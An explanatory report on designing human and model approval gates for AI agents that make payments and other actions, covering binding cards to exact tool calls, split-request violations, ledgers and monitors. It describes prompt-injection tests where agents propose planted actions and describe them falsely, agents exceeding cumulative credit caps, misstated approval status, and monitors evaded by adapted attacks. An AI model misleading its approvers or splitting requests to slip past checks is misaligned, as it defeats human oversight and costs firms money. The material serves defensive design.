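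Citigroup had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report. A near miss is a payment that the bank processes in the wrong amount but recovers. Billion-dollar mistakes therefore regularly got past the checks at entry. The figures can't show how reliable the later checks were, because they exclude payments that the bank failed to recover, as happened at first with much of the Revlon money.

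### Why more approvers would have added little

At Citibank and Bybit, every approver depended on the same display. This is an extreme form of the correlated errors in the earlier arithmetic, so adding approvers cannot reduce the risk below a certain level.

Suppose that a share s of harmful requests come with a display that misleads everyone who relies on it. For the rest, each approver has a probability m of missing the problem, independently of the others. If all n approvers must agree, the share of harmful requests that get through is

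s + (1 − s) · mⁿ

Extra approvers shrink only the second term. With s at 10 per cent and m at 40 per cent, one approver lets through 46 per cent of harmful requests, two let through 24 per cent, three 16 per cent and five 11 per cent. A second approver is well worth having, but the fourth and fifth together reduce the share by only about five percentage points, and even a hundred approvers would let through 10 per cent. Where an attacker controls the display, as at Bybit, s is close to 1 for that attacker's requests and the number of approvers hardly matters.

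To lower s, at least one person has to use evidence that doesn't pass through the shared display. Having a different job title or office isn't enough, as the Citibank case shows. A designer can test for this by asking what each approver would see if the main screen were wrong. If they would all see the same thing, the firm has only one source of evidence, no matter how many people sign.

The weak point may also lie outside the firm. The MSMT reports that in several large thefts, including the one from Bybit, North Korean hackers broke into a third-party provider rather than the exchange. The laboratory supplier depends in a similar way on the company that sells its approval software, since one change to that software could mislead both approvers at once.

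### What carries over to AI agents

These cases show that every required approver can sign the same payment by mistake, and that seniority, distance and good faith don't prevent it. They don't measure how often approval by several people fails, because they became public when they went badly wrong, while a payment that a second approver stops rarely ends up in court or in a newspaper. They are therefore not an argument for going back to one approver.

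Approvers depend on a shared display whether a person or an agent proposed the payment. The problem may be worse with an agent. Bybit's attackers had to break into another company to change what the signers saw, but an agent that writes its own approval card already controls what the approvers see. It can mislead them unintentionally, because its summary of a long task can be wrong.

The way the laboratory supplier divides the work between its approvers leaves a gap. Suppose the card shows the right account but the tool call contains a different one. Both approvers do their usual checks properly and find that everything matches, and €84,000 goes to a stranger. They have checked that the firm should make the payment shown on the card, but neither has checked that the software will make that same payment. Closing this gap is a technical job that falls mostly to the gate's software.

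Even an accurate card would not prevent an error like Citibank's. Tool calls also have default settings, and an approver who reads every value may not know what happens when one is missing. Suppose the tool used to delete the old copy of the order database also deletes its backups unless a setting called "keep_backups" is switched on. If the request omits that setting, the card names the correct database, the engineer and the head of customer orders both approve, and the backups are lost. The firm could have someone run the tool on a dummy database and check what is left, or change the default so that forgetting the setting does no harm.

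Citigroup's experience with the backup screen suggests checking workarounds too. If the agent's usual payment tool fails, someone will find another way to pay the invoice, probably through a screen that neither approver knows well. A quick glance is risky then, so the supplier could allow payments by an unfamiliar route only after the approvers have confirmed the amount in the bank's own records.

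The later check that caught Citigroup's error is harder to apply to the laboratory supplier. It worked because the money was still inside the bank, whereas the supplier's payments go to other companies. A clerk who finds an error after 90 minutes might be able to recall the transfer, or might face a dispute like Citibank's. An agent can also make many payments in 90 minutes.

The supplier can get some of the same benefit by waiting. After both approvers sign, the payment program submits the €84,000 transfer to the bank for release the next morning, a delay that matters little for an invoice that is already overdue. Before the release, a clerk who hasn't seen the approval card downloads the list of pending transfers from the bank and compares each payee, account and amount with the firm's unpaid invoices and signed contracts. Neither the agent nor the approval software can alter the bank's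 list. The clerk has to compare individual payments because a wrong €84,000 wouldn't stand out in a total the way $81 trillion did.

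## Showing approvers the exact action and executing only that

For approvers to see the same action that runs, software that the agent can't alter has to produce the approval card from the call that will run, and the approval has to be valid only for that call. The second requirement is called binding.

A truthful approval card is little use if the agent can change the account number after the vote, and binding execution to the approved action is little use if the card described that action falsely. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gate that meets both requirements and measured how much each contributes.

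### Payment codes tied to amount and payee

European payment law already contains a small version of the idea, called dynamic linking, which applies when a customer confirms an online payment with a code. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The provider must also protect what the payer sees from tampering. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options.

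The rule is less exact for batches of payments, where the code has to match the total and the list of payees. As worded, it might not prevent someone from shifting €50,000 from one payee's payment to another's within the same batch. Even this looser requirement worried the industry, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, received a question about how to tie one code to a file with thousands of account numbers.

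The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules. The final parliamentary vote is planned for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions will apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*.

An amount and a payee are enough to describe most bank transfers, but other actions, such as deleting a database, need different details. FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) applies the principle of confirming exact details to decisions other than payments, such as consenting to share particular data with a particular company. For an AI agent, the approval should cover every value in the tool call.

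### From tool call to payment

The supplier runs the gate's software on a gateway, a separate computer that holds the bank password, which the agent doesn't have. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the €84,000 payment would go through five steps.

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which rewrites the call in a standard form. This is necessary because the same payment can be written in many ways, for example with the fields in a different order. The form lists the tool, every value and its type, everyone who would receive something, the requester and an expiry time. If the call contains a field that the tool's definition doesn't include, the gateway rejects it.
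2. The gateway computes a digest of the form, which is a short fingerprint of the data. The usual method, SHA-256, turns data of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and there is no known practical way to find two calls that share one.
3. The gateway produces the approval card from the same form and shows it on the approver's phone. The card never passes through the agent, which receives only a reference number for the request.
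4. If the approver says yes, the phone signs the digest together with the reference number and a random value. It uses a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device, which signs with it only after the owner gives a fingerprint or PIN. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the agent can't produce one.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used, and executes the call that it stored in step 1. If the agent sends the call again with a different value, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

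The gateway takes a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people. The parts aren't new, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents already binds approvals to a digest, and in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) an approver's passkey signs the digest of one specific action. Long before that, the software security organisation OWASP advised banks in its *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* to follow the principle "What You See Is What You Sign" and to check the authorisation again immediately before execution.

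A digest protects only what is in the form, so the form has to be complete. It should include any settings the agent left at their defaults. Otherwise two people could correctly approve a deletion request that didn't mention "keep_backups", much as Citibank's reviewers approved a payment with two fields left unchanged. The form should also include whatever the call refers to. If the agent asks to pay everything listed in a file, a digest of the file's name would stay valid after somebody edited the file, so the form should list the payments or include a digest of the file's contents.

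Number formatting can also change the digest. Kodathala and colleagues report that Microsoft's toolkit writes some decimal numbers in its own way, so a program in another programming language would compute a different digest for three of five samples. The system would then wrongly refuse an approval, which is the safer kind of error. Storing amounts as text avoids the problem.

The gateway must also keep a record of used approvals, because an expiry time doesn't prevent reuse. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, submitted one signed approval 1,000 times during the five minutes it was valid. A program that checked only the expiry time accepted all 1,000 submissions. When the program also recorded which approvals it had received, it accepted the first submission and rejected the other 999.

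### What agent toolkits do by default

Turning on the approval feature in an agent toolkit may not ensure that the agent executes only what was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits and were able to test eight approval features for binding, which means that the values executed must match those approved. Three features passed, one passed in part, and the other four allowed the values to change between approval and execution. OpenAI's toolkit passed because it ties each approval to one set of values and rejects a resumed run if the values differ.

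The features were weaker at limiting each approval to a single use. In five of them, including OpenAI's, an approval worked a second time if someone restored the paused run from an earlier saved copy. No toolkit produced a signed record that an outsider, such as an auditor, could verify. Of the toolkits that passed structured values to the approver, only OpenClaw came with its own approval card, and the rest left the design to the developer. These findings describe default behaviour in particular versions, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. A firm buying approval software could start by changing one digit of a test payment after approval and seeing whether the payment still goes through.

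### Two cards for one payment

Suppose the agent has read a forged email and proposes to pay the supplier's invoice for a centrifuge into the wrong account. If the agent writes the card, it might look like this:

> **Approval needed.** Pay Halden Instruments' overdue invoice of €84,000 to the supplier's usual account. This is a routine payment that has already been delayed twice.
>
> Approve / Refuse

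Every checkable statement here comes from the agent, and the card leaves out the account number. For the same tool call, the gateway could produce this card for the head of accounts:

| Line on the card | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €84,000.00 to one account | The stored call |
| Payee name | "Halden Instruments" | The stored call |
| Account to be paid | DE00 1234 5678 9012 3456 78 | The stored call |
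| Account on file | **Different:** DE00 8765 4321 0987 6543 21 | Supplier records |
| Bank's name check | **No match** between name and account | The bank |
| Invoice | No. 2207, €84,000.00, unpaid, 12 days overdue | Accounts system |
| Other settings | Standard transfer, next working day, reference "2207" | The stored call, with defaults written out |
| Requester | Purchasing manager: "Settle the overdue Halden invoice" | The manager's own message, recorded by the gateway |
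| Agent's explanation | Closed; opens under the label "Written by the agent, may be false" | The agent |
| Choices | Refuse (selected in advance), approve, refer | The gateway |

The payee's name appears in quotation marks because it is only text that the agent supplied, and the money goes to the account number. In Google's protocol for payments by agents, the signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample card displays a name that the merchant chooses, so two merchants can look the same. The bank's name check helps by comparing the payee's name with the account number. The Paypers reports that euro-area providers have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025.

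Once the software can compare the account with the one on file, the supplier doesn't have to leave that decision to approvers. Changing the account on file already takes two approvals, so the gateway could refuse any payment to a different account. The card should still show the account number, because the one on file may be wrong.

Preselecting "refuse" comes from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents. It rebuilds the card from the pending action and flags a payment as risky if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount. If the user mentioned both, one tap approves the payment. That is sensible for small payments, but in the two-approver tier the requester may be the problem, so a match with the requester's words shouldn't make approval easier.

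Kodathala and colleagues add rules for the card that approvers see, whatever the action. The card's title must list every recipient. Text must look different from numbers, hidden characters must be made visible, and a long value must carry a warning when part of it is collapsed. Two different calls must never produce the same card.

The card can also contain too much. A call with 40 settings needs a layout that puts the amount and the account first, so someone has to judge which settings matter most. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 39 when they saw a chronological log of what the agent had done, and 29 when the same facts were arranged to show the consequences. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from arranging them may be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests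 fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. These results don't show what happens when the agent lies.

### Tests with false descriptions

Kodathala and colleagues tested that case with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent has an ordinary task but also receives a planted instruction to do something else. They ran 609 combinations of task and planted instruction. Each time, the agent proposed the planted action and described it as the one the user wanted.

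When the approver saw the agent's description, the attack succeeded in 54 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 65). When the approver saw the gateway's card instead, it succeeded in 3 per cent (0 to 11). Those successes were all actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

The approver in this experiment was a program, not a person. It compared the whole card with what the task called for and never overlooked a difference, so 3 per cent is the best result the card could give, and people would do worse. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever the card includes it. For that approver the new card made no difference, and the attack succeeded in 54 per cent of cases either way. When they removed the explanation from the card, the figure fell to 5 per cent.

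How real approvers divide between these two extremes is unknown. The result is still a good reason to leave the agent's explanation off the card, or at least collapsed, for actions that need two approvers. Approvers lose little, because they can read the purpose in the requester's own message, or phone the requester if it isn't there.

A third simulated approver read only the main fields and missed differences at rates the researchers assumed, such as one in five small changes to an email address. With honest descriptions, 6 per cent of attacks got past this approver on the full card and 20 per cent on a card showing only the payee and amount. The European rule's two values would therefore be too few for an agent that also sends emails and edits files. The exact percentages depend on the assumed rates.

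Binding each approval to an exact action gave the clearest results. Kodathala and colleagues tried four ways of misusing an approval already granted. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but none succeeded against the full design. This protection doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads, because the gateway compares the digests.

### Language models as approvers

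Some firms already let a language model approve an agent's requests, and models are easier to test in large numbers than people. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models from nine companies 23 requests that they should refuse and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw the user's original instruction and either the agent's description or the gateway's card, and judged each request four times.

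| | Agent's description | Gateway's card |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Weakest and strongest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |

The weakest model with the card did far better than the strongest model with the description. A firm with an unreliable AI reviewer should therefore check what the reviewer reads before paying for a better model. In one example, the agent's description was accurate but left out part of what the call would do. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. One harmful request came with the same description as a harmless one, so nobody could have distinguished them by the description alone.

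The 16 per cent refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled reports and messages with stand-in text, which appeared on the card but not in the description. Of the 103 mistaken refusals, 88 objected to the stand-in text. Without those, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The stand-in text can't explain why the models caught so many bad requests, because the share of bad requests they caught would still be 92 per cent if every refusal that mentioned the text counted as a miss.

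At the laboratory supplier, a refusal by the AI reviewer stops a request. Out of 990 legitimate requests, the reviewer would wrongly stop about 158 if its false refusal rate were 16 per cent, and about 20 if it were 2 per cent. It should wrongly refuse a smaller share of ordinary invoices than either rate suggests, because the harmless test requests were chosen to be difficult.

Including the agent's explanation made the card useless to the simulated approver that trusted it, but had almost no effect on the models, which still read the other fields.

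These results don't justify using a model as one of the two approvers. The models had instructions to approve any action that matched the user's request, and a payment to a sham company matches if a purchasing manager asked the agent to make it. The tests also used a small, fixed set of bad requests, while a real attacker could keep rewording a request until the model accepted it.

### What the proofs assume and what didn't help

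Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would break a stated property. In their model, the agent could make any call, write any explanation and read everything the gateway sent back. Tamarin confirmed that no action runs unless a person approved it first, and that each approval can be used at most once.

The first of these properties holds only if the approver decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, only the owner of a device can register its first passkey, and the page shows the card accurately. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way to break the property. The supplier can satisfy the second assumption by registering each approver's phone in person. The third is harder to satisfy because a passkey signs data without displaying it. If someone altered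 the gateway's page, an approver could read one payment and sign another, much as Bybit's executives did. The design also relies on the gateway's software, so an administrator who can change that software can defeat the design.

Showing the trustworthy card on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over showing it on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the experiments let the attacker tamper with the computer's screen, which is the danger a phone is meant to avoid, so the finding is a weak reason to do without one. A phone also gives the firm a signature it can show to an auditor.

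Even with the card and limits on the number of requests, a compromised agent that could keep asking eventually got a harmful request past the simulated approver in 45 to 60 per cent of sessions. The card also had no effect on actions that the rules allowed without approval, including large payments split into small ones where no limit applied to the total.

The gateway let approvers give a standing approval by ticking "allow similar", which permitted further requests within limits. For a simulated approver who often approved without reading, this option raised one attack's success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless click also covered later requests. It helped the more attentive approver, because there were fewer cards to misread. Approvers of an €84,000 payment may be careless on some days, so the higher attack success rate supports the supplier's ban on standing approvals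 in the two-approver tier.

### Two signatures on one digest

All of these experiments used one approver at a time. Only reasoning and a few software tests support extending the design to two approvers, and no experiment has measured whether two people with trustworthy cards catch more problems than one person does.

The main rule is that both approvers sign the same digest. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard from the company EMILIA Protocol, has each approver sign a separate message containing the digest, a random number shared by everyone in that round of approval, and a second random number unique to the approver. The system that executes the action must refuse it if any required signature is missing. The shared number prevents someone from combining an approval from an abandoned request with one from a later request. The firm's own rules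 must determine whose signatures count, since otherwise whoever presents the signatures could choose the approvers.

Any change to a request therefore voids every approval it has received. Suppose the budget holder has approved the €84,000 payment, and the head of accounts then finds a credit note for €2,000. If the head of accounts could correct the amount to €82,000 and approve it, the firm would make a payment that only one person had seen. Some toolkits let an approver edit a request before approving it. This is harmless with a single approver but has to be switched off with two. The correction becomes a new request, and both approvers vote again.

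Restarting the vote will annoy people when the correction is a typing error in a payment reference. The supplier could leave the reference out of the digest, but the agent could then change it after approval. For the few payments in this tier, restarting the vote is better.

The evidence for the extension covers only the counting of signatures. Fernandez simulated 7,000 decisions about restarting a halted agent by running seven cases 1,000 times each, using rules that required one, two or three signatures. The program accepted every complete set and rejected every set with a missing, forged or repeated signature. Because the test repeated so few cases, it is stronger evidence that the code is consistent than that it can withstand a clever attacker. Schrock reports a formal model of approval by two people out of two, which doesn't extend to other numbers. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording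 what people have authorised agents to do, lists simultaneous M-of-N approval as a planned feature.

Expiry times need adjusting when two people must approve. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, prefers permissions that last about five minutes, and Schrock's example allows 15 minutes. The supplier gives its approvers three working days because one of them may be travelling. It could keep the request open for votes that long but have the gateway submit the payment to the bank within an hour of the second approval. Just before submitting it, the gateway would check that the invoice is still unpaid and the account on file hasn't changed.

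Both approvers' cards should show the whole call, but each can also include the evidence that approver needs for their own check.

Both cards still come from the same gateway, so the approvers rely on one source for what they see. For payments above a threshold, Schrock requires a second display of the amount and the account from a source that the approval system's operator doesn't control. The obvious choice is the bank, which could send the details of the pending €84,000 transfer to the head of accounts' phone and hold the money until the head of accounts confirms them there.

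## Requests split into parts that each look harmless

Suppose Halden Instruments bills the €84,000 centrifuge in five invoices of €16,800. The laboratory supplier requires two approvers only for single payments above €20,000, so each invoice needs only one, and the firm pays the full amount without a second approval. Every card is accurate, the gateway executes exactly what each card shows, and every approver makes a defensible decision.

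This is a cumulative violation, a breach that shows only when someone considers several permitted actions together. It can come from the total, as with the invoices, or from the sequence of actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Each step is routine, but together they may leak confidential data.

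### Why a perfect check still misses it

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on one item without approval and up to $250 a day in total. In one day it makes three purchases of $90. Each is below $100, but they add up to $270, which is over the daily limit.

The third $90 purchase brings the day's total to $270, which is over the limit. If the agent had made only one earlier purchase, the same request would have brought the total to $180, which is allowed. A check that receives only the request has to give the same answer in both cases, so it either allows the breach or blocks a legitimate purchase. A more careful approver or a better model would do no better, because the request doesn't include the day's earlier spending.

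In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) sorted breaches by agents into eight classes and worked out which safeguards could detect each. A person who sees only the current action can't reliably detect any of them without also blocking legitimate work. They derived this from what such an approver is shown, not from tests on people, so an approver who remembers earlier actions might do better.

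### Four types of breach

Kurady and colleagues distinguish four types, each with its own repair:

| Type | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Permitted actions add up to more than a limit, and no check covers the total | Add a check on the total |
| Threshold laundering | A check correctly finds a figure below a limit, and a later step pushes the figure over it | Repeat the check on the final figure |
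| Authority creep | Several steps each change the evidence that determines who must decide, so the case never reaches the right person | Trace the evidence back to its original form |
| Context collapse | Each summary is faithful to the previous one, but the last has lost facts that would change the decision | Return to the original file |

The three $90 purchases are a cumulative sum violation. In the example of threshold laundering, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager if the customer's losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the check lets the agents quote a price automatically. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer issues the quote without a manager seeing it.

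Despite its name, threshold laundering can happen without bad intent, as can the other three types. The insurer's agents read both documents correctly and applied the rule correctly to the figure they had. Running the check last would fix this case, but it would then need the findings from every earlier step, so it would no longer check one step in isolation.

Authority creep can keep a case from reaching the person who should approve it. In one example, an insurer refers any account with three or more significant problems to someone senior, and an agent finds four. One is later explained as a mistaken address, another is removed as a duplicate, and a third is judged too small to matter. Only one problem remains, so the account stays with the automatic process. Any one of these decisions alone would have left three problems, enough for a referral.

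Context collapse removes facts from what the approver reads. In another insurance example, the original file contains five facts that matter, but the summary given to the underwriter contains only one. An intermediate summary keeps a past loss of $180,000 but drops the note that it is under investigation, so even a very careful underwriter can't take the investigation into account.

These examples are invented, so they can't show how common such breaches are. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of breach in a simulated company. Five customer-service agents dealt with the same customer in turn, and each could grant credits up to its own limit. A finance agent reviewed larger requests. The company also capped credits at $40 per customer per quarter, and the agents together exceeded this cap in 47 of 60 runs, at least once with each of the ten models tested. The agents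 could look up earlier credits, but they did so less often and granted larger sums when under stronger pressure to meet performance targets.

### When the parts reach different approvers

Split requests can be harder to spot when several people share the approvals. One person who handled every payment might notice the third invoice from Halden. If five people share the smaller payments and the software picks one at random each time, the chance that the same person gets all five invoices is 1 in 625. About 96 per cent of the time, somebody will get at least two, which already add up to €33,600. But to connect them, that person would have to remember the first invoice when the second arrived, perhaps a week later.

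Choosing approvers at random makes it hard for a dishonest requester to know whom to win over, but it can also send related requests to different people. Sending each request to the person who knows most about it can have the same drawback. Suppose the agent asks a database engineer to approve copying customer records to a test server. Two days later it asks the head of IT support to approve a login to that server for an outside contractor. The engineer doesn't know about the contractor, and the head of support thinks the server holds only test data. If both say yes, the contractor can read the customer records. Adding a second approver to each request would help only if someone saw both requests or someone reviewing the login knew the server held customer records.

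Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case at a financial firm that must keep its advisers' secrets from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither step breaks a rule by itself, but the exchange may breach the barrier between advisers and traders. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that software that has followed the whole sequence should decide when to ask for approval and show the approver the relevant history. They propose this as a design and report no experiments.

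The record of an approval can also change as agents pass it on. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, 38 of 150 runs ended with an email that misstated whether a customer's discount had been approved or submitted for approval. At the laboratory supplier, "accounts has approved this" might refer only to the first of five invoices. The gateway should therefore check every approval's status in its own records and ignore what the agent writes about it.

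### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

If a breach is spread across several requests, approvers need to see the history of requests. Hossain and colleagues tested a design for showing it, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The error rates in the earlier comparison of M-of-N rules come from the same study.

In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

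The ledger's card shows the restriction in the user's own words, the exact file and recipient, and the attachment's source, which was raw invoice rows. The approver can open the recorded events that support the listed source. The card doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the approver has to judge that.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, made a total of 960 decisions. Each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

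| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact values, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
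| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger's advantage over a log of the same facts may be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger did save about five seconds per decision.

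The ledger gave no visible benefit for breaches that depended on a chain of several steps, such as a file made from another file made from confidential data. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests (23 per cent) with the ledger and the same number with the log. The ledger's overall rate was similar, so its users didn't find these cases unusually hard. With only 30 decisions per interface, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't convey a long chain and suggest showing each step.

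Approvers took twice as long per decision with the ledger as with the short description, an extra 17 seconds, and found the work more demanding. That delay is trivial for one €84,000 payment but not when repeated for a hundred small ones. Approvers in a real firm would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger needs monitoring software that records each tool call and tracks which files came from which. The study's participants saw correct statements, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor's accuracy separately. They ran it on 120 cases in which an agent was about to break a restriction, made up of five versions of each of 24 scenarios. It flagged 107 (89.2 per cent), missed seven, and reported too little information in the other six. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases.

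The monitor caught 38 of 40 breaches that were visible in the request itself and 69 of 80 cumulative breaches. It caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative breaches without its record of what had built up over earlier steps, and 48 without its record of which files came from which.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking a person. With one small language model, the number of runs in which unsafe actions went ahead fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and with another it fell from 58 to 7. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Each check took about 24 milliseconds. Where a restriction is precise enough for software to apply, blocking looks more reliable than asking an approver.

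The monitor caught 86 per cent of cumulative breaches, but only 75 per cent when the researchers changed the attacks to evade it. When some tools failed to report what they had done, it caught 64 per cent and blocked every uncertain case, so only 77 per cent of harmless tasks finished. A breach that the monitor misses will not appear on any approver's card, so a second approver is unlikely to catch it.

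### Limits over a period of time

When actions are harmless individually but exceed a limit together, the simplest remedy is to cap the total. Pandey and colleagues tested this with an agent that shared details from a user's calendar, where the user had consented to only a certain amount of disclosure overall. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that amount in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose reduced the breaches only to 20. With a guard that kept a running total, there were no breaches, and none of 120 harmless runs were blocked. A second model never exceeded the limit, even without a guard, so how much the guard helps depends on the model.

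A daily limit that resets at midnight lets an agent pay €19,000 at 23:50 and another €19,000 at 00:10. A rolling window avoids this by always covering the previous 24 hours or 30 days. The total must also include payments still awaiting approval. Otherwise, if the agent submits two €12,000 payments at once, each is checked as if it were the only one. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by agents, prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in a single step, with no other request processed in between.

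The limit must also hold when an agent delegates work. In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for coordinating agents, an agent that hands over part of a task gives up part of its budget, so the two agents can't spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its budget by handing work over. The developers have fixed this, but the bug shows that the software that tracks budgets needs testing too.

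Limits take little effort to run but are hard to set well. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, point out that several agents can divide a plan so that each stays within its own limit. A limit on the total paid to each supplier also fails if the same supplier appears under two names. Totaling payments over longer periods and broader groups catches more of these cases but also delays more honest payments.

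### Tracing where data came from

To detect that a contractor is about to receive customer records, the software has to label the records and pass the label on to every copy and every file made from them. The gateway then checks the labels when the agent asks to share a file or open a server. A spending limit can't detect this kind of transfer.

To avoid losing track of a secret, the ledger's monitor keeps the label on any file made from labelled data. This can cause false alarms when nothing confidential reached the new file. The firm also has to store the full history and connect every tool to it. Kurady and colleagues note that if one step deletes the original evidence, no later check can reconstruct it.

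Having all the records may still not be enough to detect a split request. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) divided protected information among teams of AI agents and had a central reviewer check the combined record. When the information was spread as widely as possible, 19 of 168 cases remained unresolved because the software couldn't connect the pieces to one protected object, even though every piece was available.

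Some leaks contain no confidential text to trace. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant might offer one free slot when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and a different one when it is a confidential interview. Either message is fine by itself, but the choice of slot gives the interview away. Nine language models almost never objected when checking single steps. When given both runs together, eight flagged every case and the ninth flagged 17 of 30. An approval gate is the wrong safeguard for this kind of leak. A firm could instead rerun the same task with different private details and compare what the agent sends.

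### Approving a whole plan with a budget

Approvers can also judge the parts together before the agent begins. Wang and colleagues describe products that request one decision about a plan instead of a separate decision about each step. Devin, a coding agent, requests approval of its plan and again when the code is ready for review.

Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of requests and shows the approver how the steps fit together. But as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent often can't know all its steps in advance because it may discover what it needs only after seeing intermediate results. A detailed plan will therefore change often, and someone must approve each change, while a vague plan gives approvers little to judge.

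A budget makes a vague plan safer. It can limit the total sum, the accounts that may receive money, the people who may receive data, and the time allowed. If an action would exceed any of these limits, the request goes back to the people who approved the plan. Actions in the two-approver tier should still need approval of the exact action, even with a budget. Approvers who agree to "Buy a centrifuge for up to €84,000" haven't approved payment to any particular bank account.

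### One approver who follows the whole task

A person who sees every request in a task doesn't depend on someone else to pass on the important facts. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) divided a bank's checks on a customer among AI components and counted the facts lost when information had to pass through two handovers to reach the component that needed it. With one older model, a chain of three components lost 9 of 16 such facts, and a coordinator with assistants lost 22 of 26. A single agent that handled the whole case lost none of 16. A stronger model, also now outdated, lost 1 of 30 in the chain and 1 of 18 with a coordinator.

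Newer models may lose even fewer facts, and people writing notes to each other may do better or worse. The direction of the result still favours keeping one person on the task. Because of the lost facts, some customers missed a check they needed, and others faced one that the missing fact would have ruled out.

Having one approver follow a whole task takes more of that person's time and reduces their independence somewhat. Someone who has approved four steps may be reluctant to refuse the fifth, because refusing suggests that the earlier approvals were mistaken. The laboratory supplier can limit this by having a second approver review each request without having seen the earlier ones. If it picks approvers at random, it should draw the first one once per task instead of once per request. The requester still can't choose that approver, and at least one person sees every part.

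### A recheck just before the final step

An approval can go out of date while an action waits to run. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message whose recipient's details have changed, and a delivery that the agent can't confirm. If the agent retries that delivery, it may send the same thing twice.

The supplier's gateway already checks that an invoice is unpaid and that the account on file is unchanged before it sends a payment to the bank. It should also recalculate the totals then, to prevent threshold laundering. It has to use the original invoices and the bank's records, because a total supplied by the agent could contain the mistake the recheck is meant to find.

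The recheck takes little computing time, but it can annoy approvers, because a payment that fails goes back to them after they thought they had finished with it. It also covers only the figures that someone thought to include.

### Five invoices for one centrifuge

For the laboratory supplier's agent, a good rule is to choose a payment's tier by the largest of three sums: the payment itself, all payments to the same company or bank account over the past 30 days, and the value of the order it belongs to. The 30-day total includes the new payment and any others still pending. If Halden sends its five invoices within a month, the number of approvers depends on which sums the gateway uses:

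| Invoice | 30-day total for Halden | Using the payment alone | Adding the 30-day total | Adding the order's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €16,800 | One approver | One approver | Two approvers |
| 2 | €33,600 | One approver | Two approvers | Two approvers |
| 3 | €50,400 | One approver | Two approvers | Two approvers |
| 4 | €67,200 | One approver | Two approvers | Two approvers |
| 5 | €84,000 | One approver | Two approvers | Two approvers |

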